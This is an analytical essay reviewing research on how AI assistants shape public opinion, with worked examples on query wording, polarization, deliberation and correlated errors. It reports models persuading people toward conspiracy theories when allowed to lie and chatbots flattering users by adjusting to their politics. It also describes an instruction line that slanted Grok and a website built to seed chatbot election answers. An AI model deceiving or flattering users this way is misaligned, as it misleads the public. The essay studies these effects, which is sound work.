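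Caffeine makes a good worked example. Someone who wonders whether coffee is bad for her could search for "caffeine health risks", which presumes part of the answer, or for "caffeine health risks and benefits", which doesn't. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for the risks, the benefits or both, and then to rate caffeine's effect on health, with higher numbers meaning healthier. The averages were 3.51 after the search for risks, 4.43 after the search for both, and 5.06 after the search for benefits. The effect of each loaded wording is its distance from the neutral one:

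effect of asking about risks = 3.51 − 4.43 = −0.92

effect of asking about benefits = 5.06 − 4.43 = +0.63

Search terms were assigned at random, so prior beliefs can't explain the gap. The wording alone can't explain it either. Leung and Urminsky showed 251 other people the same page of results and told each of them it came from one of the three searches. Their beliefs did not differ according to which search they were told about, so the gap came from what Google returned. In a similar experiment, 346 Dutch students searched for either the risks or the benefits and then picked an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated drink was chosen by 52% of those who searched for benefits and 36% of those who searched for risks.

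What this does to a whole population depends on how the loaded questions divide. About 25% of the caffeine queries that people wrote for themselves leaned one way. Suppose, to invent the split, that 15 people in 100 ask about risks, 10 ask about benefits and 75 ask neutrally. The average effect is then

(15 × −0.92 + 10 × 0.63) ÷ 100 = −0.075

Fifteen people end up nearly a point more worried about caffeine than if they had asked a neutral question, but worry across the population hardly changes. To this extent, the hopeful view is right about harm across people, because users slant their questions in different directions.

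Biases in how people word their questions don't cancel out when a whole group shares them. In the weeks after the 2020 US election, people in states with a higher Republican vote share were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the same phrases about Biden. The correlation between vote share and wording was 0.53. Millions of separate requests can therefore drive two halves of a country apart, even though each person chose freely what to ask.

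The wording of a query also affects what people believe after reading an assistant's answer. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that ChatGPT had written to opposed queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Its answers acknowledged the other side. The one about caffeine's benefits, for example, also listed insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Readers' beliefs still differed in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, gas prices and crime. With Google, the gap was much larger for nuclear energy (1.39 standard deviations), about the same for gas prices (0.54) and smaller for crime (0.29). A written answer with a caveat is therefore not reliably better or worse than a page of links.

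Software can correct some of the slant in a user's request before it answers. When Leung and Urminsky typed "nuclear energy is good" into the AI version of Microsoft's Bing, it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons" instead. It didn't do this consistently, though, and loaded questions about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs. A broader search also doesn't always help. Someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need to read about its height, and where false claims about a subject are common, a broader search can expose some people to more of them.

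### What the request leaves to the assistant

A user's request determines less of the answer than people who hold this view assume. Leung and Urminsky asked 793 people to write their own question about how age affects mental ability, then sent each question at random to one of two chatbots. Both ran on ChatGPT and gave answers of about 250 words. One had hidden instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other had hidden instructions to give a balanced view with several perspectives. People who got the balanced chatbot ended up with a more favorable view of how mental ability changes with age, averaging 3.98 against 3.40. Because the chatbots were assigned at random, the difference came from the instructions, which users could not see.

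The experiment measured how favorable people's beliefs were, so it can't show which chatbot left them better informed. People rated the two chatbots about equally useful and relevant. This matters for the hopeful view because users who can't tell that an answer is narrow have no reason to complain or switch to a rival, so demand won't correct the problem. Stray and colleagues note that feed settings that do nothing can still leave users more satisfied. A person who types her own question may likewise feel more in charge of the answer than she is.

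The sister's question about asthma doesn't determine whether the answer begins with the warnings, which sources it draws on, or whether it mentions a reaction that affects one person in a million. The assistant could use a health agency, a newspaper or a patients' forum. The company can also change the answer to the same question, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

Creators may also compete for a place in an assistant's answers. When an assistant searches the web, its software picks a few pages from a great many, so a supplement seller who wants to appear in the answer has a reason to write for that software. This competition is less visible than competition for a place in a feed, because the user may see only the finished text.

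Earlier answers can also shape later questions, as they did for the distrustful man. He still chooses every subject, but only in the sense that people who followed activists on X chose whom to follow. Studies of search give little reason to think that people correct this drift on their own. Leung and Urminsky prompted some of their 130 participants to search a second time. The final beliefs of those participants correlated with their starting beliefs at least as closely (0.73) as the beliefs of people who searched once (0.58). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a long conversation with an assistant would involve far more than two questions.

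What people see elsewhere also affects what they ask. After forty fever videos, the brother might ask an assistant himself, and his question would probably be "why is this vaccine making so many people ill?" The assistant would be answering a request, but the premise would have come from the feed. Zu found something similar around the 2024 US presidential election. After the Associated Press called the race for Trump, Americans' political conversations with AI became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while comparable conversations in other countries did not. The number of political conversations hardly rose. Pull delivery did not prevent the election result from changing the tone of people's requests.

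Users sometimes ask for things that would harm them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should override a person's wish to watch dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder. The same problem arises when someone with an eating disorder asks an assistant for a 600-calorie-a-day diet plan. Her request may matter to a court deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't make the plan safer.

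### People who do not ask

A drawback of pull delivery is the loss of incidental exposure, which means coming across news while doing something else. Feeds provide a good deal of this exposure. According to Pew Research Center figures cited by Gauthier and colleagues, a quarter of American adults get their news mainly from social media, and half get it there at least sometimes. Many of them presumably opened the app for something else.

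Ranking had already reduced the supply of news in feeds. News organizations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, but only 11.3% of those in the ranked feeds. At 94 posts a day, the median in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a user would see about 25 posts from news organizations a day in a chronological feed and about 11 in a ranked one. An assistant that only answers questions would show none unless the user asked about something in the news. Users may scroll past most news posts without learning anything, so the loss in knowledge is probably smaller than the loss in posts. The loss also depends on whether people use assistants instead of feeds or alongside them.

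However, Zu points out that assistants take on requests that might otherwise have gone to a search engine, a government website, a helpful acquaintance or nobody at all. Explaining a form or drafting an appeal makes it easier to deal with a bureaucracy, and people who find official language hard may benefit most, provided they know there is something to ask about.

Suppose a county opens a grant for heating bills in October, with a deadline in December. A woman who reads about it in the local paper asks an assistant to help with the application and finishes in ten minutes. Her neighbor used to hear about such things from friends' posts, but now she spends that time with an assistant and misses the deadline. A review of every answer the assistant gave that autumn would find no error that made the neighbor miss the grant, because she never asked about it. The company could have the assistant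 send her local news without being asked, but that would bring back push delivery and the choices about what to send.

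## The view that assistants draw opinion together

The argument from pull delivery is only that assistants do less damage than feeds. Several writers also think that feeds have pulled people's beliefs apart and that assistants will bring them closer together. They see correlated answers as mostly good, because people who get similar answers from a well-informed source end up with more facts in common.

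### Converging and diverging media

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes between diverging and converging communication technologies. A diverging technology gives people more varied accounts of the world than they had before, so their beliefs move further apart. A converging technology gives most people much the same account, so their beliefs move closer together.

His older example of divergence is the printing press. Lutherans could print their ideas in bulk, while earlier heretics such as the Lollards had no press. Readers could also compare texts that a 12th-century monk would never have seen side by side, and so noticed contradictions. His modern example is social media, where the same company may show two neighbors contradictory versions of events.

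Matthews's example of convergence is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts, and the figure was still 75% a decade later. Matthews attributes the newscasts' similarity to the small number of competitors, since a station gains less by being different when it has two rivals than when it has dozens. All three networks also relied heavily on officials and politicians for their stories.

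Matthews thinks assistants, like television, draw opinion together. After a US immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, people on X argued about whether she had tried to run him over. Some of them asked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answered that she hadn't, which annoyed many of the conservatives reading. Matthews reports similar answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. He argues that developers train these models on very similar text, and that a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context.

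Matthews is not sure that assistants draw opinion together, mainly because of sycophancy. A user whose assistant supports his delusions has moved away from what everyone else believes. Matthews suspects this happens to a minority of users after very long exchanges, but he admits he doesn't know.

Technologies also don't divide neatly into those that centralize and those that don't. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reaches a similar conclusion about AI but points out that printing centralized some things too. It helped London's English displace other varieties and let states keep uniform laws and tax records. The effect may depend on how many producers a technology allows, whatever the medium. Feeds and assistants both come from a few large companies, but millions of people write the posts in a feed, while a handful of models write the assistants' answers.

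### Influence moving back to experts

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Dan Williams makes a claim about the direction in which people's opinions move, whereas Matthews's claim is about how far apart they are. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams at length. According to those quotations, he thinks social media exposed voters to opinions that many others already held and that elites had kept out of view, and made it easier to organize around them, rather than brainwashing people with fake news. He thinks assistants shift influence back toward experts.

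Williams argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid partisan or false answers. They hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and such answers make the product worse and can lead to lawsuits. Hvylya, a news site, reports that Williams sees chatbots as an unexpected version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts and explain them to the public. According to his essay's subtitle, assistants will only "partly" reverse what social media did.

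The commercial argument has a weakness, since customers may prefer to be flattered, as the participants in the trials by Cheng and colleagues did.

Either Matthews or Williams could be right even if the other is wrong. If everyone moves one point toward the experts, the average changes but people stay as far apart as before. People could also come to agree more by adopting the same mistaken view, which would leave them less well informed.

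### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

In a March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure both movements. Hvylya describes most of his method, and a 2026 UnHerd critique by James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, describes the last step.

1. Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' policy preferences and beliefs.
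2. He created simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people. Half had no political background, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans.
3. He had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with these users.
4. He used data from the polling firm YouGov on which partisans prefer which chatbot to match simulated users to chatbots.
5. He worked out each user's new position as a weighted average of the starting position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

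On average, all the chatbots moved users away from the extremes. Grok pushed toward the center-right, which moved most people rightward but moderated conservative hardliners. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed toward the center-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy claims that are over-represented among people who post on social media, such as a link between vaccines and autism.

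The last step matters more than it seems to. As a formula it reads:

new position = 0.8 × starting position + 0.2 × position of the chatbot's response

On a scale of opinion from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), three hypothetical users start at −8, 0 and 8, so the outer two are 16 points apart. The table shows where the users end up under three hypothetical ways an assistant might answer them.

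| How the chatbot answers | User at −8 | User at 0 | User at 8 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 for everyone | −6.2 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 12.8 |
| At 1 plus half the user's own position | −7.0 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| A quarter further out than the user | −8.4 | 0 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

The formula moves every user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer, so the gap between users must shrink whenever the answers are closer together than the users are. The simulation therefore assumed that people move toward an answer and couldn't test whether they do. It did show that chatbots answer hardliners in less extreme terms than the hardliners use themselves.

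That finding is useful because simulated users let a researcher raise the same topic with every chatbot many times while changing only the politics of the person asking. Doing this with real people would be slow and expensive. But simulated users can't show whether a committed conservative would believe Grok when it disagreed with him, or whether he would have asked about the subject at all. Rosen-Birch adds that language models tend to be agreeable, so a simulated user giving way in an argument is poor evidence that a person would.

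He also disputes the 20% weight, which he says Burn-Murdoch took from experiments published in *Science* in which researchers had told models to persuade people. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) likewise describes research into how persuasive chatbots can be, rather than how persuasive they are when someone asks an ordinary question. A smaller weight would weaken the convergence, but opinions would move apart only if some people reacted against the answer or accepted only the parts of a balanced answer that they liked.

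The critique is less fair on sycophancy. Rosen-Birch says that Burn-Murdoch completely ignores it, but Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners still moved toward the center when the chatbot knew their politics. Other evidence does suggest that chatbots adapt to their users' politics. *AI Pandering* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, had language models play users with different politics who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok still adjusted to them in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. This needn't contradict Burn-Murdoch, since the gap also narrows in the second row of the table. Answers would widen it only if they were more extreme than the users.

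His comparison with social media also has a gap. He showed earlier that people who post hold more radical views than the population, but not how their posts affect readers. The results of field experiments on feeds are more mixed than his contrast suggests, since X's ranking moved some users to the right without making them more hostile to the other party.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

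People have changed their minds after talking to a model. The best-known demonstration is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024), in which belief in conspiracy theories fell and stayed lower. This was encouraging for anyone who hopes that assistants will rebuild a shared set of facts, because conspiracy believers have a reputation for being hard to persuade.

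In a follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Models substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it, and the true side had no consistent advantage. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward.

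Some results favored the truth. Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard arguments against the conspiracy theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for it. Arguments against the theory also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for it changed them little. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

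Whether assistants draw opinion toward the truth depends on their response policy, which the developer sets through training and instructions. The chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's analysis hardly ever endorsed conspiracies under their ordinary policies, and Costello and colleagues show the effect of replacing such policies with worse ones.

### How far apart people end up

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether a whole group's opinions moved closer together, which none of these conspiracy experiments did. Its standard for telling good influence from bad comes from deliberative polls, in which organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups and question experts with competing views, and the organizers survey them again. The change in their answers is a rough guide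 to what the public would think if it had time to look into the matter.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of twelve topics from four earlier polls, which together covered 65 proposals on matters such as taxes, voting and energy. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest, a control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

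The average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. That gives Williams some support, if we accept that the polls show what informed citizens would think. Burn-Murdoch had found Grok pushing one way and its rivals the other, but Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models on any of the twelve topics after allowing for the number of comparisons. The models may differ little, or the participants may have been spread too thinly across topics and models to detect a difference.

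Matthews's claim did worse. Hewitt and colleagues measured how far apart people were by the standard deviation of their answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure, in points on the scale | After talking to a model | After the deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion on the US political questions | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

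A group's average view can move toward informed opinion while its members' views move further apart. Suppose five voters rate a tax proposal at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and after talking to an assistant they rate it at 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10. The average rises from 5 to 6, but the standard deviation also rises, from 2.0 to 2.6, because the strongest supporter moved the most and the strongest opponent didn't move at all.

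The evidence that opinions moved further apart is weak. The spread of opinion rose by a statistically significant amount compared with the same people's earlier answers, but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). If discussing policy had no effect on spread, about 7 in 100 experiments would still show a difference at least this large. The partisan gap barely changed (p = 0.71), and Hewitt and colleagues had not preregistered that analysis. The safer reading is that talking to a model did not bring people together and may have pushed them slightly apart.

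This still doesn't fit the formula in the simulation. If opinions had a standard deviation of 3 and the model gave everyone the same answer, the formula would predict a fall to 2.4. No comparable fall occurred with real people. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot is more likely than a stranger with opposing politics to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test it. Ten minutes of chat may also be too little. A deliberative poll involves much more discussion, and part of its effect may come from meeting people who disagree.

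Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration, where the facts had changed since the polls, so their experiment provides little evidence about some of the issues that most divide Americans. It also compared assistants with deliberation, which hardly anyone would otherwise have been doing. Someone who spends half an hour asking an assistant about taxes instead of reading a hostile feed might end up closer to his neighbors in opinion than he would have been, even if the conversation itself brings nobody together.

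### Posts that people write with ChatGPT

Assistants also affect public opinion through what their users publish. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, compared millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. They scored each comment by how closely its wording matched that of liberals and conservatives in speeches to Congress.

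After the release, liberal authors wrote more liberal comments and conservative authors more conservative ones. The average shift was large enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile. The ideological shift occurred mainly among people who had rarely posted before, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help, such as greater length and more predictable wording. Civility improved more widely, even in comments that people seem to have written themselves.

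Wang and colleagues trace the polarization to echoing, the tendency of AI-assisted comments to take the side of the post they replied to. Echoing strengthened the shared view when a liberal answered another liberal and softened the disagreement when a liberal answered a conservative. The second effect was smaller, so the forum as a whole became more polarized.

This study is about posts that people write with an assistant, not answers that they read, and a forum can polarize even if no reader changes their mind. The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from writing style. They tested whether the 2022 midterm elections or a trend across Reddit could explain the shift and concluded that this was unlikely. The shift they measured might also be in wording rather than opinion. A model writes more like a politician than most Reddit users do, so a comment that it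 has polished might contain more of the phrases heard in Congress even if the user's opinion has not changed.

Other research on AI-written posts found a shared slant rather than an echo of other people's opinions. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, researchers asked models from several companies to improve posts on disputed subjects, sometimes telling them to keep the original meaning. The models still tended to shift posts in similar directions, for instance toward gun control and against the death penalty. The task probably explains some of the difference, because a model helping someone answer a post can agree with the post's author, while a model editing a draft has only the draft and its own leanings to work from.

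### Whether people converge on the right thing

Even perfect convergence would be good only if people converged on something true or sensible. Matthews himself gives a counterexample. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, Smith's opinions on civil disobedience would have been unremarkable on CBS. Viewers shared a picture of the world, as admirers of that era recall, but the picture was slanted, and with so few networks it was hard to challenge.

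Burn-Murdoch writes that chatbots lead people toward "more moderate and expert-aligned stances". From Arse to Elbow (2026), a personal blog, objects that moderate views and expert views often differ. It gives the example of climate change, where news organizations undermined an expert consensus by giving time to lobbyists and motivated skeptics for the sake of balance. Similarly, on a scale where 0 means that vaccines never cause autism and 10 means that they often do, experts are at 0 and the moderate position is 5. A chatbot that moved everyone toward the middle would make most people less accurate.

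Some direct evidence about accuracy comes from Britain. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that about a third of chatbot users had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the 2024 election. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that in an accompanying trial, people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount as people who searched the internet. This held on all four issues tested, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. The sessions were short and covered only one country and a handful of models.

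For factual questions, assistants seem to move people toward the truth about as well as a search engine. The trial doesn't show an improvement for people who would otherwise have searched, and it included no group reading a social media feed, the comparison that matters most to Matthews and Williams. The result also doesn't guarantee that AI will move people toward the truth in other settings. In the *Science* persuasion research that LSE summarizes, the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

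Mistakes may also be harder to notice when they fit mainstream opinion. The Argument observes that chatbots tend to err in that direction and seldom toward the fringe. That makes wild falsehoods rarer, but it doesn't help when mainstream opinion is wrong, as it was at CBS in 1961. In the British survey, 62% of users saw chatbots as politically neutral, so many of them would have little reason to look for a slant.

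A company can also change which view people converge on. The Oxford researchers rebuilt a feature on X that lets users ask Grok to explain a post, and found that the rebuilt version treated posts against abortion more favorably than posts in favor of abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line, which told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

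Outsiders can try the same thing by writing pages for assistants to find. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one man runs and builds with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about the American elections. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. These citations don't prove that the answers were wrong or that they changed anyone's vote. But voters who got matching answers from different companies' assistants could easily have taken them as independent confirmation, when both might have drawn on the same website.

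## The view that harm comes from many people getting the same answer

On one view, the main danger of assistants is that they give many people similar answers. Feeds do much of their damage by amplifying posts. An assistant has no pool of posts to amplify, but it can repeat one mistake to everyone who asks the same thing. Proponents therefore see correlated errors as the distinctive risk of assistants. People who expect assistants to draw opinion together count that similarity as a benefit.

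A hypothetical bank run illustrates this view. A false rumor spreads about a sound bank, and all one million customers ask an assistant whether their savings are safe. Each has a 1% chance of getting an answer alarming enough to make them withdraw their money. The bank can easily handle 10,000 withdrawals in a day, but it runs out of cash and has to close if more than 50,000 people come at once.

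### The average and the spread

Call the number of people N and each person's chance of a harmful answer p. The correlation r describes how closely any two people's outcomes are linked. At r = 0, one customer's bad answer tells us nothing about another's, and at r = 1 either everybody gets a bad answer or nobody does. Then

expected number harmed = N × p

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

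The first formula contains no r because averages add up the same way whether or not the outcomes are linked. The variance measures how far the total is likely to stray from its average. Each person contributes p × (1 − p) to it, and each pair of people adds 2 × r × p × (1 − p), because the pair is counted in both orders. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

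| Correlation r | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 50,000 | Chance of more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 | practically 0 | practically 100% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 | about 9% | about 9% |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 1% | 1% |

At r = 0.1, the chance of a bank run can't be worked out from the standard deviation alone, because it also depends on how the errors are linked. The table assumes a single flaw that the model either has or lacks. There is a 9.2% chance that the model has the flaw, in which case 10.9% of customers get an alarming answer. Otherwise none do. Each customer's overall risk is still 1%, and the correlation is 0.1.

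The correlation in this example comes from not knowing in advance whether the model has the flaw. If it does, about 109,000 people withdraw their money and the bank closes. The value of r does not measure how similar the wording is. Two customers may be equally alarmed by different sentences, or only one of them may act on the same sentence.

If harms simply add up, correlation between errors makes no difference to the average harm. The slightly alarming answer about asthma delayed 5,000 vaccinations among a million readers. A thousand separate advisers making their own mistakes at the same overall rate would delay the same number on average, so a health service that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer them.

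Correlation matters when damage starts only above some threshold. If customers' errors were independent, the bank would run out of cash only on a day about 400 standard deviations worse than average. A shared flaw gives it a 9% chance of closing, even though no customer's own risk has gone up. Hospitals, telephone lines and fuel stations also have limits that ordinary demand doesn't reach.

More correlation isn't always worse, though. In the table, a bank run is more likely at r = 0.1 than at r = 1, because weaker correlation produces smaller disasters more often, and these are still big enough to close the bank. If the bank could pay only 5,000 people a day, independent errors would close it almost every time, while perfectly correlated errors would close it one time in a hundred. Correlation does the most damage when a system can absorb the usual number of mistakes but not a much larger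 number.

### When a second opinion has the same source

Correlation can also do harm without a threshold, by making it harder for people to check one another. Suppose an assistant is right nine times out of ten on a yes-or-no question about a medicine. A woman asks it, and her husband asks a different one that is equally reliable. If their errors are independent, both get the right answer 81% of the time, both get the wrong one 1% of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 18%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

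0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8%

If one model wrote both answers and always repeats itself, the answers always agree and are still right 90% of the time. But the couple no longer get the warning that a disagreement would give. With independent answers, at least one would be wrong in 19 cases out of 100, and the two would disagree in 18 of those. The couple may also feel as sure as if they had two independent opinions.

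Something similar could happen among a much larger group. If a friend, a pharmacist and a newspaper columnist all consult the same assistant before giving their views, a person who asks all three gets one opinion, even if she thinks she has three. Before assistants, the three might also have relied on a single source, but only if they had all chosen it.

### A better ranking with a worse result

The best-known theoretical result on shared algorithms comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which studies competing firms that all rely on one ranking of job applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. They show that a shared ranking can make decisions worse on average even if nothing unusual happens. Earlier critics of monoculture had usually worried about a sudden shock, like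 a disease that kills the crop.

Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own judgment or an algorithm that is more accurate. The firms' own judgments are independent, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same list. Each firm hires the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's judgment but leads to worse hires on average when both firms use it than when neither does. Both firms will still choose this algorithm, whatever the other does.

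The first condition is that, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top name is on average better than its second. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good applicant available.

A small example based on one of the paper's ranking models shows where the loss comes from. Three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. A private ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time.

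| | Average value of first hire | Average value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use private judgment | 7.14 | 5.27 | 12.41 |
| Both firms use the shared algorithm | 7.36 | 5.00 | 12.36 |

When two firms rank applicants with the same algorithm, the firm that hires first chooses better than it would by private judgment. The second firm must then take the next name on the same list, whose errors have already influenced the first firm's choice, whereas with private judgment it would have assessed the remaining applicants afresh. Neither firm gains by being the only one to return to private judgment, because it would be less likely to get the best applicant when it hires first.

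The losses are often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the shared ranking lowers the total by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases where a positive total turns negative, because a bad employee can cost more than he produces. But the loss disappears once the algorithm is much more accurate than private judgment. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list has no effect, and in an example with 15 applicants and a different pattern of errors, a firm does better by using the same list as its rival. A later analysis, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), sets an upper limit on the welfare loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other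 models.

How much of this carries over to assistants depends on the kind of advice. The hiring model's central assumption is that one firm's choice takes something away from the other, which isn't true of most advice. If the sister gets vaccinated on an assistant's recommendation, a million other people with asthma can still get the same vaccine. The assumption does hold when people ask which apartment to apply for, which small restaurant to try on Saturday or which specialist has a good reputation. If an assistant sends everyone to the same specialist, the advice is excellent for the first callers, but the rest end up on a waiting list.

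The model's assumption of an identical list fits assistants less well, because their answers vary between users, and how much they vary has to be measured. Its assumption that people otherwise judge independently is also doubtful. People without an assistant often read the same newspaper or the first page of the same search results, so their errors were already correlated, and only the increase in correlation counts against assistants. The firms in the model also know how accurate each ranking is, whereas a person choosing between an assistant and a friend usually doesn't.

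*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared algorithms against most objections, but accepts that many independent judges can do better than a single judge of the same quality because together they bring in more information. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm tends to favor options that are already well understood, so everyone learns less about the alternatives. Advice from AI assistants could have the same effect. If an assistant recommends the same exercise to everyone with back pain, nobody finds out whether a different one works better. Hedden and Raghavan propose combining several algorithms into one, which can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they aren't sure that anyone could build it in practice.

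### People whom every system fails

Correlated errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use the term outcome homogenization for cases where the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. They found that training systems on shared data reliably made it worse, but results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for their own products.

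If a million people each put a health question to five assistants, and each assistant fails 10% of them, there will be 500,000 bad answers in total, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, only about 10 people get five bad answers, and nearly everyone else who gets a bad answer could notice that the assistants disagree. If all five assistants fail the same people, 100,000 people get only bad answers. These might be people with a rare enzyme disorder that makes a common painkiller dangerous, about whom the training data contained very little. Asking a second assistant is a sensible precaution for other people, but it would not help them.

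Hedden and Raghavan think this objection fails for hiring. An applicant rejected by one firm may still get the next job, because the first firm has hired its favorite and the runner-up is now first on everyone's list. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Different algorithms can also exclude people, since an applicant whom every firm ranks second can end up jobless if each firm has a different favorite.

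However, good answers aren't scarce the way jobs are. Giving the man with the enzyme disorder a correct answer takes nothing from anyone else, so a greater variety of assistants could reduce the number of people who never get one. Because good answers aren't scarce, most advice avoids the loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe in hiring, but the argument of Bommasani and colleagues becomes stronger, since the best reply to it depends on scarcity.

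### One bias, repeated across a network

A small bias that always points the same way can also grow as people influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) modeled this for AI that edits the posts people write to each other. The same paper reported a slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

In the model, each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Everyone repeatedly updates it by mixing the opinion they started with and the posts they see from the people they follow:

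new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the edited posts

The number λ measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post slightly toward its own neutral point ν:

edited post = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

When m is close to 1, the edits are light. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes and who influences everyone in the network.

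Suppose that the average person starts at 0.4, that ν is 0.8 and that m is 0.9. A single round of edits moves the average post by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually moves by

0.04 × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m)]

When λ falls from 0.3 to 0.1, meaning people are less stubborn, the multiplier rises from about 1.9 to 4.7, and average opinion settles near 0.59 instead of 0.476. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with editing behavior estimated from an actual model's output, the eventual shift was as much as 8.9 times the one-off bias. The effect was strongest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side.

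The biases have to push in a consistent direction to move the average opinion, because different biases can cancel out even when each is as strong as a single shared one. If half the users had an AI with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half had one at 0, the average neutral point would be 0.4, and the average opinion in this example wouldn't move.

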